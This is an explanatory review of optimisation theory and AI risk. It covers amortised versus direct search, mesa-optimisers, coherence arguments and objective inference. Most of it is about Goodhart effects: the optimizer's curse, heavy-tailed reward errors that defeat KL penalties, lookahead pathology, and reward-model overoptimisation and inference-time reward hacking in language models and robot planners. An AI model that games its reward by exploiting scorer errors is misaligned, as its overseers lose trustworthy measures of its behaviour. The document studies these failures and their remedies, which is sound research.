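Beren Millidge draws the distinction behind this view in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser works out its answer when the problem arrives. In situation x, it searches for the action a with the highest score(x, a). Monte Carlo tree search does this, since it builds a new tree for every move. An amortised optimiser does the work in advance. Its designers collect situations x₁, x₂, … together with good answers a₁, a₂, …, and training looks for the parameters θ of a function f that minimise

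Σ error(f_θ(xᵢ), aᵢ)

In a new situation, the system just computes f_θ(x). Amortising a computation means spreading the time it takes over many uses. Suppose a search takes ten seconds per problem, and the designers run it on a million problems to get their examples. If the trained network answers in a hundredth of a second, then after about a million uses it has saved as much time as the ten million seconds spent searching, not counting training time.

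The same scorer can be used for direct or amortised optimisation. Best-of-n is direct because it generates and rates new candidates for every request. Reinforcement learning is amortised because it changes the model until a single sample tends to score well. Millidge argues that a network trained this way repeats and generalises whatever earned reward in the past, rather than trying to get reward when it acts. He thinks shard theory describes agents of this kind, while the classic fears about AI concern direct optimisers.

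As computing power grows, a direct optimiser approaches the best answer, while an amortised one approaches the best possible prediction of the answers in its data. For example, someone might ask a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. No such book is in the training data, so a perfect model of that data would write what people today write when they imagine one. Millidge concludes that amortised systems should mostly stay close to the behaviour they were trained on, and that the main risk is that they generalise badly. One reader objected that developers could also spend unlimited computing power on generating data, and that an agent that had explored everything would have come across the dangerous solutions and could learn them.

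### Why Millidge expects mixtures

Planning takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions, when chance matters or when much of the situation is hidden. Small errors in the world model also grow over a long plan, until the predictions are useless. A learned function avoids both problems but depends on its data. A chess program needs millions of games to learn to play without search, whereas search requires only the rules and a lot of computing power.

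Many successful systems therefore combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves, using one learned function to suggest them and another to estimate the value of a position without playing it out. People also seem to do both, acting mostly from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and planning when it is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mixture that is mostly amortised, though he calls himself highly uncertain. If he is right, designers may find a scorer to retarget but still have to deal with many habits learned under the old goal.

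### Does training favour an inner search?

Wentworth argued for inner search on the grounds that one general search needs fewer parameters than many separate solutions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not look for the shortest program. It adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance. The post's example is a network that can take 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation this network uses to compare options is unavailable for making the first option good. Human programmers like short programs that search because their time costs more than the computer's, and the post suggests that this habit has shaped researchers' expectations of neural networks.

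In the comments, a defender of the simplicity argument repeated that simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible parameters. The post's author answered that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. For example, if a model is just a large table of numbers, almost no setting of those numbers has a description shorter than the table.

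Wentworth again replied that search need not mean checking complete plans one by one. The author agreed that skilled problem-solvers rarely do that, but would not call what they do very search-like. Part of this dispute is about the word "search". Retargeting depends on whether some part of the network accepts a goal and returns a plan, however few plans it compares, and experiments would have to determine that. The author also allowed that some networks might search. A network trained on random mazes has no shortcuts to learn, so it might well do so. Future training methods might also force networks to be compact, much as evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome.

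### Why should the goal be fixed?

Even a system that does search may not have one lasting goal. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions the view that an advanced AI will have a fixed final goal that directs all its other abilities. On that view, abilities such as working out what people are thinking serve subgoals, and nothing the AI learns while pursuing a subgoal can change the final goal. An agent that already has a fixed goal has reason to protect it, but that doesn't explain how the goal became fixed.

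People are the obvious counterexample, since their aims vary with the situation and change over the years. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues that much of the standard reasoning about AI risk assumes goals that never change. Without fixed goals, agents with very different aims might not tend to seek the same resources, or the tendency might take a different form.

### An objective for every behaviour

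Some well-known arguments seem to show that capable agents must have objectives. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. A trader could keep repeating these swaps, taking three pennies each round and leaving the person with the drink they started with. According to these arguments, an agent should avoid such losses by giving consistent values to the things it cares about and maximising their expected sum.

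Rohin Shah replied that this rules out no behaviour. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises the function from the argmax debate that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, and so does Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. The circular trader's customer may also be content, if they wanted to make exactly those swaps. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed agents, but he argues that the mathematics of expected utility doesn't show that they will.

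*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this but argues that a system will seem goal-directed to anyone who finds it useful to model it as a maximiser. The trivial objective is not useful because nobody can write it down without already knowing every twitch. But someone who knows that a strong chess program is trying to win can predict the result of a game against a beginner without predicting a single move. This makes "having an objective" meaningful, but also a matter of degree that depends partly on what the observer knows.

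### Many planners and objectives for one behaviour

Inferring an objective from behaviour raises a harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" for any rule that turns an objective into behaviour, so a person's planner includes all their skills and biases.

Suppose someone can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. If the only possible objectives are R, which scores tea 1 and coffee −1, and its negative, −R, then there are four possible planners.

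| Planner | Choice under R | Choice under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Tea | Coffee |
| Minimiser | Coffee | Tea |
| Always tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

Four of the eight combinations lead to tea, two with R and two with −R. An observer who starts by giving all eight the same probability will still give R a 50% probability after watching the person take tea a thousand times. If the observer instead starts out 90% sure that the person is a maximiser and gives the other 10% to "always tea", seeing tea raises the probability of R from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, but only because of that assumption about the planner.

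A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R behave identically, but the difference matters when someone connects the inferred objective to a different planner. An AI that infers R and maximises it will serve the person tea, while one that infers −R and maximises it will always serve coffee. More observations don't distinguish the two. If the café runs out of tea and the person takes coffee over water, that fits both a maximiser that scores tea, coffee and water 2, 1 and 0 and a minimiser that scores them −2, −1 and 0. In general, any objective fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the objective is.

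Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both planner and objective, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with an objective that scores everything 0
- a planner that maximises the immediate score, with an objective that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else
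- a planner that minimises the immediate score, with the negative of that objective

Any pair of planner and objective that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these pairs contain little more. A sensible account of a person must also specify their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account must include the size of each such effect. Even if someone found this account, adding one minus sign to the planner and another to the objective would produce an account of nearly the same length with the opposite objective.

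Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd pairs and the minus signs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and give informal arguments for this. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want.

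An observer who sees only a system's behaviour can't identify its mesa-objective without assuming something about how the system plans. These results concern only that kind of observer, and researchers can also look inside a network. The results don't show that people or networks lack objectives.

### A 2019 attempt to learn both together

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn both the planner and the reward from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, moving around small grids. A neural network represented the demonstrator's planner, and training adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together until they reproduced the demonstrations.

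When training started from scratch, the network predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, but an agent that planned with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. That figure was the same for all 12 demonstrators, so the inferred rewards seem to have contained almost no information about what any of them wanted. The researchers then trained the network to plan competently before showing it the demonstrations. It now predicted only 64% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, but the inferred rewards earned 86% of the maximum on average across all the demonstrators. The improvement came from assuming that demonstrators are roughly competent, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Learning the biases also did better than assuming that every demonstrator was optimal, which earned 67%. But the neural planner was imprecise. The rewards inferred from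 an optimal demonstrator earned 98% with an exact planner, compared with about 87% with the neural one.

### Can heuristics be just as dangerous?

A system without a scorer could still do great harm. One reader of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* took language models' skill at imitating people who pursue goals as a sign that something close to search happens inside them. Another answered that, with so much training, heuristics could produce the same behaviour without search. Which reader is right may not matter to people who get in the system's way, because heuristics good enough to run a company would include heuristics for raising money and dealing with rivals.

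The distinction matters more in unfamiliar situations, where a search can find a plan unlike anything in the training data but a habit may fail. This is a reason to expect amortised systems to be safer, but it applies less to mixtures. Millidge warned that a learned function might contain a direct optimiser, which *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* describes as almost exactly what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. He thought this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops. But a language model's output becomes part of its next input, so a search could extend over many passes. The systems in Wei and colleagues' survey go further, because programmers have added an explicit tree search to the model, and the scorer in them is easy to find.

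### Internal conflict and the pull towards goals

Grace thinks Shah's argument leaves out what happens inside an agent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, an agent whose behaviour fits some objective may still have conflicting preferences, and so a reason to change.

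Grace's more practical example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some strange objective would justify this sequence, but if the program's aims are good memberships and low prices, it has a reason to weigh them more consistently. Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with much the same aims, pursued with less waste. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a preference for a particular sequence of trades. On average, resolving such conflicts should therefore make agents more goal-directed.

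She admits that nobody knows how strong this force is, and people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter in *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural* (2023) argued that once part of a mind is coherent, it will reach its aims more efficiently than the rest and can win over the other parts. The reply was that values may be inherently context-dependent. Someone who likes quiet in libraries and noise at parties has no conflict to resolve. Grace makes a similar concession about an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner might want to correct it, but the agent has no reason of its own to change.

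A coherent agent might also care about how it acts rather than how the world turns out. One writer describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximiser whenever the maximiser's next trade is legal, and otherwise does nothing. An objective of Shah's trivial kind describes this program exactly, so the program is consistent, yet it has no drive to make money by other means. The usual answer is that developers train AI on long tasks and reward results, which favours agents that care about results. This argument is stronger than the one about circular trades, but it relies on a prediction about how people will train AI, and different training could make it false.

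### Goals without a utility function

*On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that an intelligent agent's goal is a model of how it wants the world to be, the same kind of thing as its model of how the world is. A utility function can score any possible world but usually depends only on simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model is detailed but works best near its target. An architect with an ideal cathedral in mind knows how the parts should fit together and can keep adjusting the design towards it, but might be unable to say how much worse some other cathedral would be, or what odds of getting it would be acceptable. The post compares this to Demski's control processes, such as a missile correcting its course without rating all the ways it could miss. Far from the target, the agent still has to select between options, as when a student who wants to run a large company must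 first choose a career.

A commenter offered the working example of decision transformers, networks that learn to predict records of behaviour, such as video games played by people or programs. To get good play, the user tells the network that the player went on to win and asks what the player did next. The network has no utility function, and it may be unable to estimate its chance of winning. It does not reliably choose the best action. Suppose the recorded players made a common move in 90% of games, winning half of them, and a rare move in the other 10%, winning 80% of those. The rare move then accounts for 0.08/(0.45 + 0.08), or about 15%, of all wins, so the network makes the better move only about 15% of the time. Its goal is a separate input that the user can change, even though the network contains no scorer and no search over plans.

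## Does more search against an imperfect scorer help or hurt?

Many planners do have an explicit scorer, and their designers must decide how hard to search with it. Whether more search helps or hurts depends on the scorer's errors, especially how large the worst ones are and which plans they affect. The example of plan C suggests that searching harder does more damage, but chess programs generally play better when they search more.

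### The optimizer's curse

An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if its estimates are correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Suppose that each option i has a true value μᵢ and an estimate vᵢ that is too high as often and as far as it is too low. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. The proof, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) presents it, takes one line:

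μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because the agent chose k, so vₖ is at least as high as vₘ. The second holds because no option is worth more than m. The last term averages zero because m doesn't depend on the estimates. The first term, the true value of the choice minus its estimate, therefore averages zero or less, and averages below zero if there is any chance of choosing wrongly.

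An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate can greatly overestimate its value, which is called the optimizer's curse. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an expected disappointment (how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value) of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. The agent picks the best of these three options 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls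 to 0.07.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, described earlier, is to choose by expected true value instead of by the raw estimates. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, this makes the average disappointment zero. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, the correction lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins with labels estimating their contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the box with the exact label is the best choice.

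The curse does not imply that the winner is a bad plan or that a shorter search would have found a better one.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the true values of the possible plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. Because true value and error contribute equally to the score, a plan's expected true value is half its score.

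The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The best score among 100 plans therefore averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The winner's true value averages half of that, 1.77, whereas a perfect scorer would find a plan worth 2.51 on average. The chosen plan is worth about 1.77 less than its score on average, but it is still far better than a plan picked at random, which averages 0.

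More generally, if the true values have standard deviation σ_V, the errors have standard deviation σ_X, and M(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's true value averages

M(n) × σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

The expected true value of the best-scoring plan keeps growing with n however noisy the scorer is. With errors three times as large, the best-scoring of 100 plans is still worth 0.79. But the growth is slow, because M(n) is never more than √(2 log n), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. With the original error size, the planner would have to score about two million plans to double the true value from 1.77 to 3.55.

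### When more search hurts

Either of two changes to this example reverses the result. In the first, one plan in a thousand triggers a fault in the scorer that adds a random bonus of between zero and a million points. Any search that includes a faulty plan will almost certainly choose one, and its true value will be no better than average. In the second, the scorer gives the exact value of 99% of plans. The other 1%, which are unlike anything in its training data, are all worth −2, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan in each case.

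| Plans scored | Normal errors | Rare faults | Unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The faults are a rough stand-in for heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so a single extreme value is not very surprising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of the true value, the effect of extreme selection depends on the error's tail. If that tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error. The average true value of high-scoring plans then approaches the average of all plans as the score rises, so the selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail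 is light enough and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of high-scoring plans grows without bound, because a very high score usually comes from a good plan with a moderately lucky error.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the base model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ when t is large. A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 by scoring above 1,000 on one output in 100, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15. It can get at least the same increase by scoring above a million on one output in 100,000, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while its true value stays practically the same as the base model's. The proof shows only that such policies exist. The researchers think ordinary training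 with a fixed KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy, which might still do well.

Two open reward models, the scorers used to train language models, were tested for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found only small gains from extremely improbable text. A policy that used the best such string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 but an average score only about 0.02 higher. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although no search could cover all possible strings.

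Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that more search helps if the errors depend on the plan. In another of their examples, the scorer is exactly right about plans whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but noisy about the ordinary plans in between. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a score above 5 is nearly 20,000 times as likely to belong to an ordinary plan as to one truly worth more than 5. Although the scorer is unbiased at every level of true value, the highest-scoring plan will almost always be worth 1 or less, however long the search goes on.

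### Game trees in which looking deeper gives worse moves

Researchers encountered a form of this problem in game-playing programs around 1980. Minimax, the classic search method for two-player games, looks a certain number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. Dana Nau and others found artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves, an effect now called lookahead pathology.

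One cause is that minimax can amplify errors in the estimates, as *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts. Suppose a program misjudges whether a position is won or lost 10% of the time. If both of a player's moves lead to lost positions, the program will wrongly find a winning move if it misjudges either one, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. The optimizer's curse thus recurs at every level of the tree. If both moves lead to won positions, the error rate falls to 1%, so the overall effect depends on the mix of positions.

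Deeper search usually helps in real games, and the most common explanation is that neighbouring positions there tend to be good or bad together, whereas in the artificial games their values were unrelated. The evaluation also matters. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) found that minimax behaved pathologically with an evaluation that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but normally with one that also recognised them higher up.

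The effect also occurs in real games, though less often. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found it in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) concluded that looking too far ahead generally harmed a Pokémon program. Each extra turn required more guesses about the opponent's choices, hidden information and random events. Its developers therefore limited the search depth, and the program ranked 33rd in the world.

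Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that Monte-Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions when it searches more. They built artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the search for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Of the chess positions they sampled, 40 to 50% had critical rates above 0.9, but the paper did not show that more search leads to worse decisions in actual chess.

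Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that the pathology can occur with perfect evaluations. A search that explores very widely averages over whole branches of the tree, and deep in these games a good branch and a bad one contain almost the same proportion of won positions. So some failures of deeper search come from how it combines scores, and a better scorer would not fix them. They advise users to plot decision quality against search effort before relying on more computing time.

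### The empty translation

Machine translation is a cleaner case because researchers could compare the usual search with an exact one. A neural translation model gives each possible translation a probability, and a program searches for the most probable one. The usual method, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one so far.

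In a test on 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, beam search with a width of 10 failed to find the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Its translations still scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a human translation. Exact search always found the most probable translation, but scored only 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation contained no words.

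A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, which puts long translations at a disadvantage. A 20-word translation in which each word has a probability of one half has a total probability of about one in a million, so an empty output with a probability of one in 100,000 scores higher. The empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne then required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, and many came out barely longer than that.

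Dividing the log probability by the length helped much more. On the shorter sentences where this test was feasible, exact search then scored 36.4, about the same as beam search with the same correction and slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. This simple change to the scorer removed nearly all the harm from exact search. A larger model also gave empty translations less often, for 25.8% of sentences.

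*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that translation quality peaked at a beam width of 10 and declined at larger widths as the outputs became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still describes the empty string as often the model's most probable output, and recommends evaluating the search and the model separately. Systems that sample their text, as chatbots usually do, avoid this failure because they don't search for the most probable output.

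### Robots that plan with human preferences

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested how this affects robots whose scorers come from human preferences. They started with a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, an MPPI planner took the policy's intended actions for the next 20 steps, generated 256 noisy variations, and averaged them, weighted exponentially by their scores. The search was gentle at a temperature λ of 3 and hard at 0.01.

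The scorer was a small network trained on pairs of recorded clips, each labeled with which clip was better. For two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a hopper, the labels came from crowd workers. For a simulated arm, they came either from a noisy program or from the researchers, who did not know which clip was which. In the main experiments, the planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so errors in the world model could not explain poor results. As a control, the researchers also ran the planner with the true reward as a perfect scorer. The table gives true returns, where higher is better.

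| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 program labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 program labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

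With 300 human labels, hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The scorer agreed with 97% of the human comparisons held out from its training, the highest rate of any scorer in the study.

When the scorer was the true reward, hard search did very well on every task except the hopper, so on the other tasks the damage came from the learned scorer. The hopper did worse under hard search even with the true reward, because the planner forecast only 20 steps ahead, too few to reach the falls that hard search led to. Part of the hopper's loss is therefore due to the planner.

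More labels helped on the drawer task, where hard search with 2,000 program labels raised the return from 899 to 948. On the plate task, hard search with that many labels still cut the return from 977 to 319. On the window-opening task, search helped with every number of labels, raising the return from 295 without selection to between 375 and 392. The random variations lowered the return much less there, and using the scorer to choose among them more than offset the loss.

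The human labels failed because the person could not tell apart the two options in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers replaced all the labels with the true ranking, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. It opened in 6 of 10 again after they removed 55 pairs at random, but never when they instead removed the 55 the person could not judge. The variations a planner compares are often very similar, so it needs a scorer that can rank close cases, and accuracy on clear comparisons is weak evidence of that ability.

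The effect also appeared when a learned world model replaced the simulated physics. Search still helped with the perfect scorer, but harder search with the learned scorer lowered the return from 377 to 255 on the cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. A scorer that used camera images ranked held-out pairs about as well as the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

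### How far the planner can trust its scores

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage from two quantities. One is the error spread σ, the standard deviation of the scorer's errors over the planner's own proposals. An error that raises every score equally has no effect on the choice, so it doesn't count. The other is how far the planner moves from treating all the proposals equally. If plan i gets wᵢ times its equal share of the weight, the distance moved is

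s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

The apparent gain from selection is the average of (wᵢ − 1) × scoreᵢ, and the true gain is the same expression with true values. Their difference is the average of (wᵢ − 1) × errorᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products like this can't exceed the product of the two spreads, so

|true gain − apparent gain| ≤ σ × s

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Choosing the best of 256 plans has an apparent gain of about 2.8, but s is √255, or about 16, so the true result could be a loss of 5.2. Spreading the weight evenly over the top quarter has a smaller apparent gain of 1.27, but s is √3, so the true gain is at least 0.4.

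The search should stop when the next unit of distance would add less than σ to the apparent gain. The best weights for this purpose have the form

wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/λ), with λ × s = σ

where c makes the weights average 1. A plan's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no selection can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all its proposals equally. With true returns and scores on a matching scale, this happens when the two have no positive correlation over the proposals.

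The square of s is the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, as the policy moved to rarer and more extreme outputs, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 100 million. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore blocks the policies that a KL penalty fails to prevent.

The bound guarantees against the worst arrangement of errors, which may be far from typical. With a hard search over n plans, the possible loss grows like √n and the apparent gain only like √(2 log n), so the guarantee gets worse as n grows. Yet in the example with independent normal errors, the average true gain keeps rising. Bakshi and Bose tested their rule with the true error spread at 2,042 states, and it never lost. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard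 deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

To use the rule, designers need to know the error spread, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure. One drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true returns on the planner's proposals. The hopper scorer's correlation was only 0.08 step by step on the recorded data, but 0.66 on the proposals. Recorded clips differ from one another in other ways than the planner's proposals do, so a scorer can rank one set well and the other poorly. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes.

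Bakshi and Bose therefore calibrate on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks each pair, and c is the share that the scorer orders in the same way. The estimated correlation is

ρ = sin(π × (c − 0.5))

and the estimated error spread is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer gets 75 pairs right, ρ is 0.71 and the error spread is 71% of the score spread. If it gets 50 right or fewer, the planner does not search.

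With pairs ranked by true return, this was the safest remedy in the study. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs on the plate and in all 50 on the drawer with program labels, and kept 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return. With human labels, the robot did not search under this rule, and it again opened the drawer every time. But on these tasks the robot would have done better by running the cloned policy without a planner. The rule's advantage is that its losses are small when it fails. On the window task, the rule was conservative and lost some of the gain from search.

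A deployed robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs, and calibration can't detect a mistake that this person shares with the scorer. When the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer ranked them, the planner searched too much and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when the other researcher ranked them, and also when a correction accounted for the many pairs the first researcher had called ties.

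Labelling episodes produced by the planner improved the scorer. When the researchers spent half of a 500-label budget on these episodes, the return under hard search on the drawer rose from 504 to 834. When they also used five scorers and subtracted the scorers' disagreement from their average score, the return reached 975, which was better than the cloned policy's.

All these results come from simulations with small networks, and most figures average only ten runs. The arm's human labels came from two people, both of them the researchers. The guarantee covers the selection among proposals, not the full process of acting and replanning.

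### Best-of-n in language models

The standard evidence on language models is a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones. True reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then levelled off or fell, as summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). This decline is called reward-model overoptimisation. True return followed similar curves in the robot experiments, although the decline began immediately on the drawer and the plate.

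Kwa and colleagues point out that errors would not produce such a decline if they were light-tailed and independent of true value. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Alternatively, they suggest that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails.

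Aouad and colleagues add the number of labels to the law. In their model, where the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use and may start to exploit errors. The divergence of best-of-n grows like log n, so on this account n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The gain rises very slowly with data. If labels are the limiting factor and p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by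 only about a quarter.

For questions with a correct answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. In small samples the averages decide, while in large ones the spreads do. If correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy first rises and eventually falls towards zero. With normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

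n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about 7 samples. If their spread is 1.2, this takes about 270,000 samples. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore make the problem irrelevant in practice. Yano and colleagues estimate the two distributions from unlabelled scores and stop sampling early when the formula predicts that wrong answers will overtake correct ones, but this assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. Even when correct answers win in the end, the chance of failure falls only as a power of the number of samples, whereas with a perfect checker it falls exponentially.

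*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that on some problems, the average reward of best-of-n falls short of a good policy's by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, where ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. An answer that the model writes about once in n attempts hardly affects the typical error, so the scorer's error on that answer can be about √n times as large, and a search of n samples will probably find it. The robot planner's bound has the same √n factor. In the robot study, Bakshi and Bose also tried choosing the best of n noisy actions. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, this was worse than taking one noisy action once n reached 16, but with 2,000 comparisons it was better for every n they tried.

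*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says that true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, for a broad class of selection methods. However, the case of independent normal errors shows that this depends on the scorer. The paper proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak, which is also the aim of quantilizing. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead recommends pessimism, which lowers uncertain scores.

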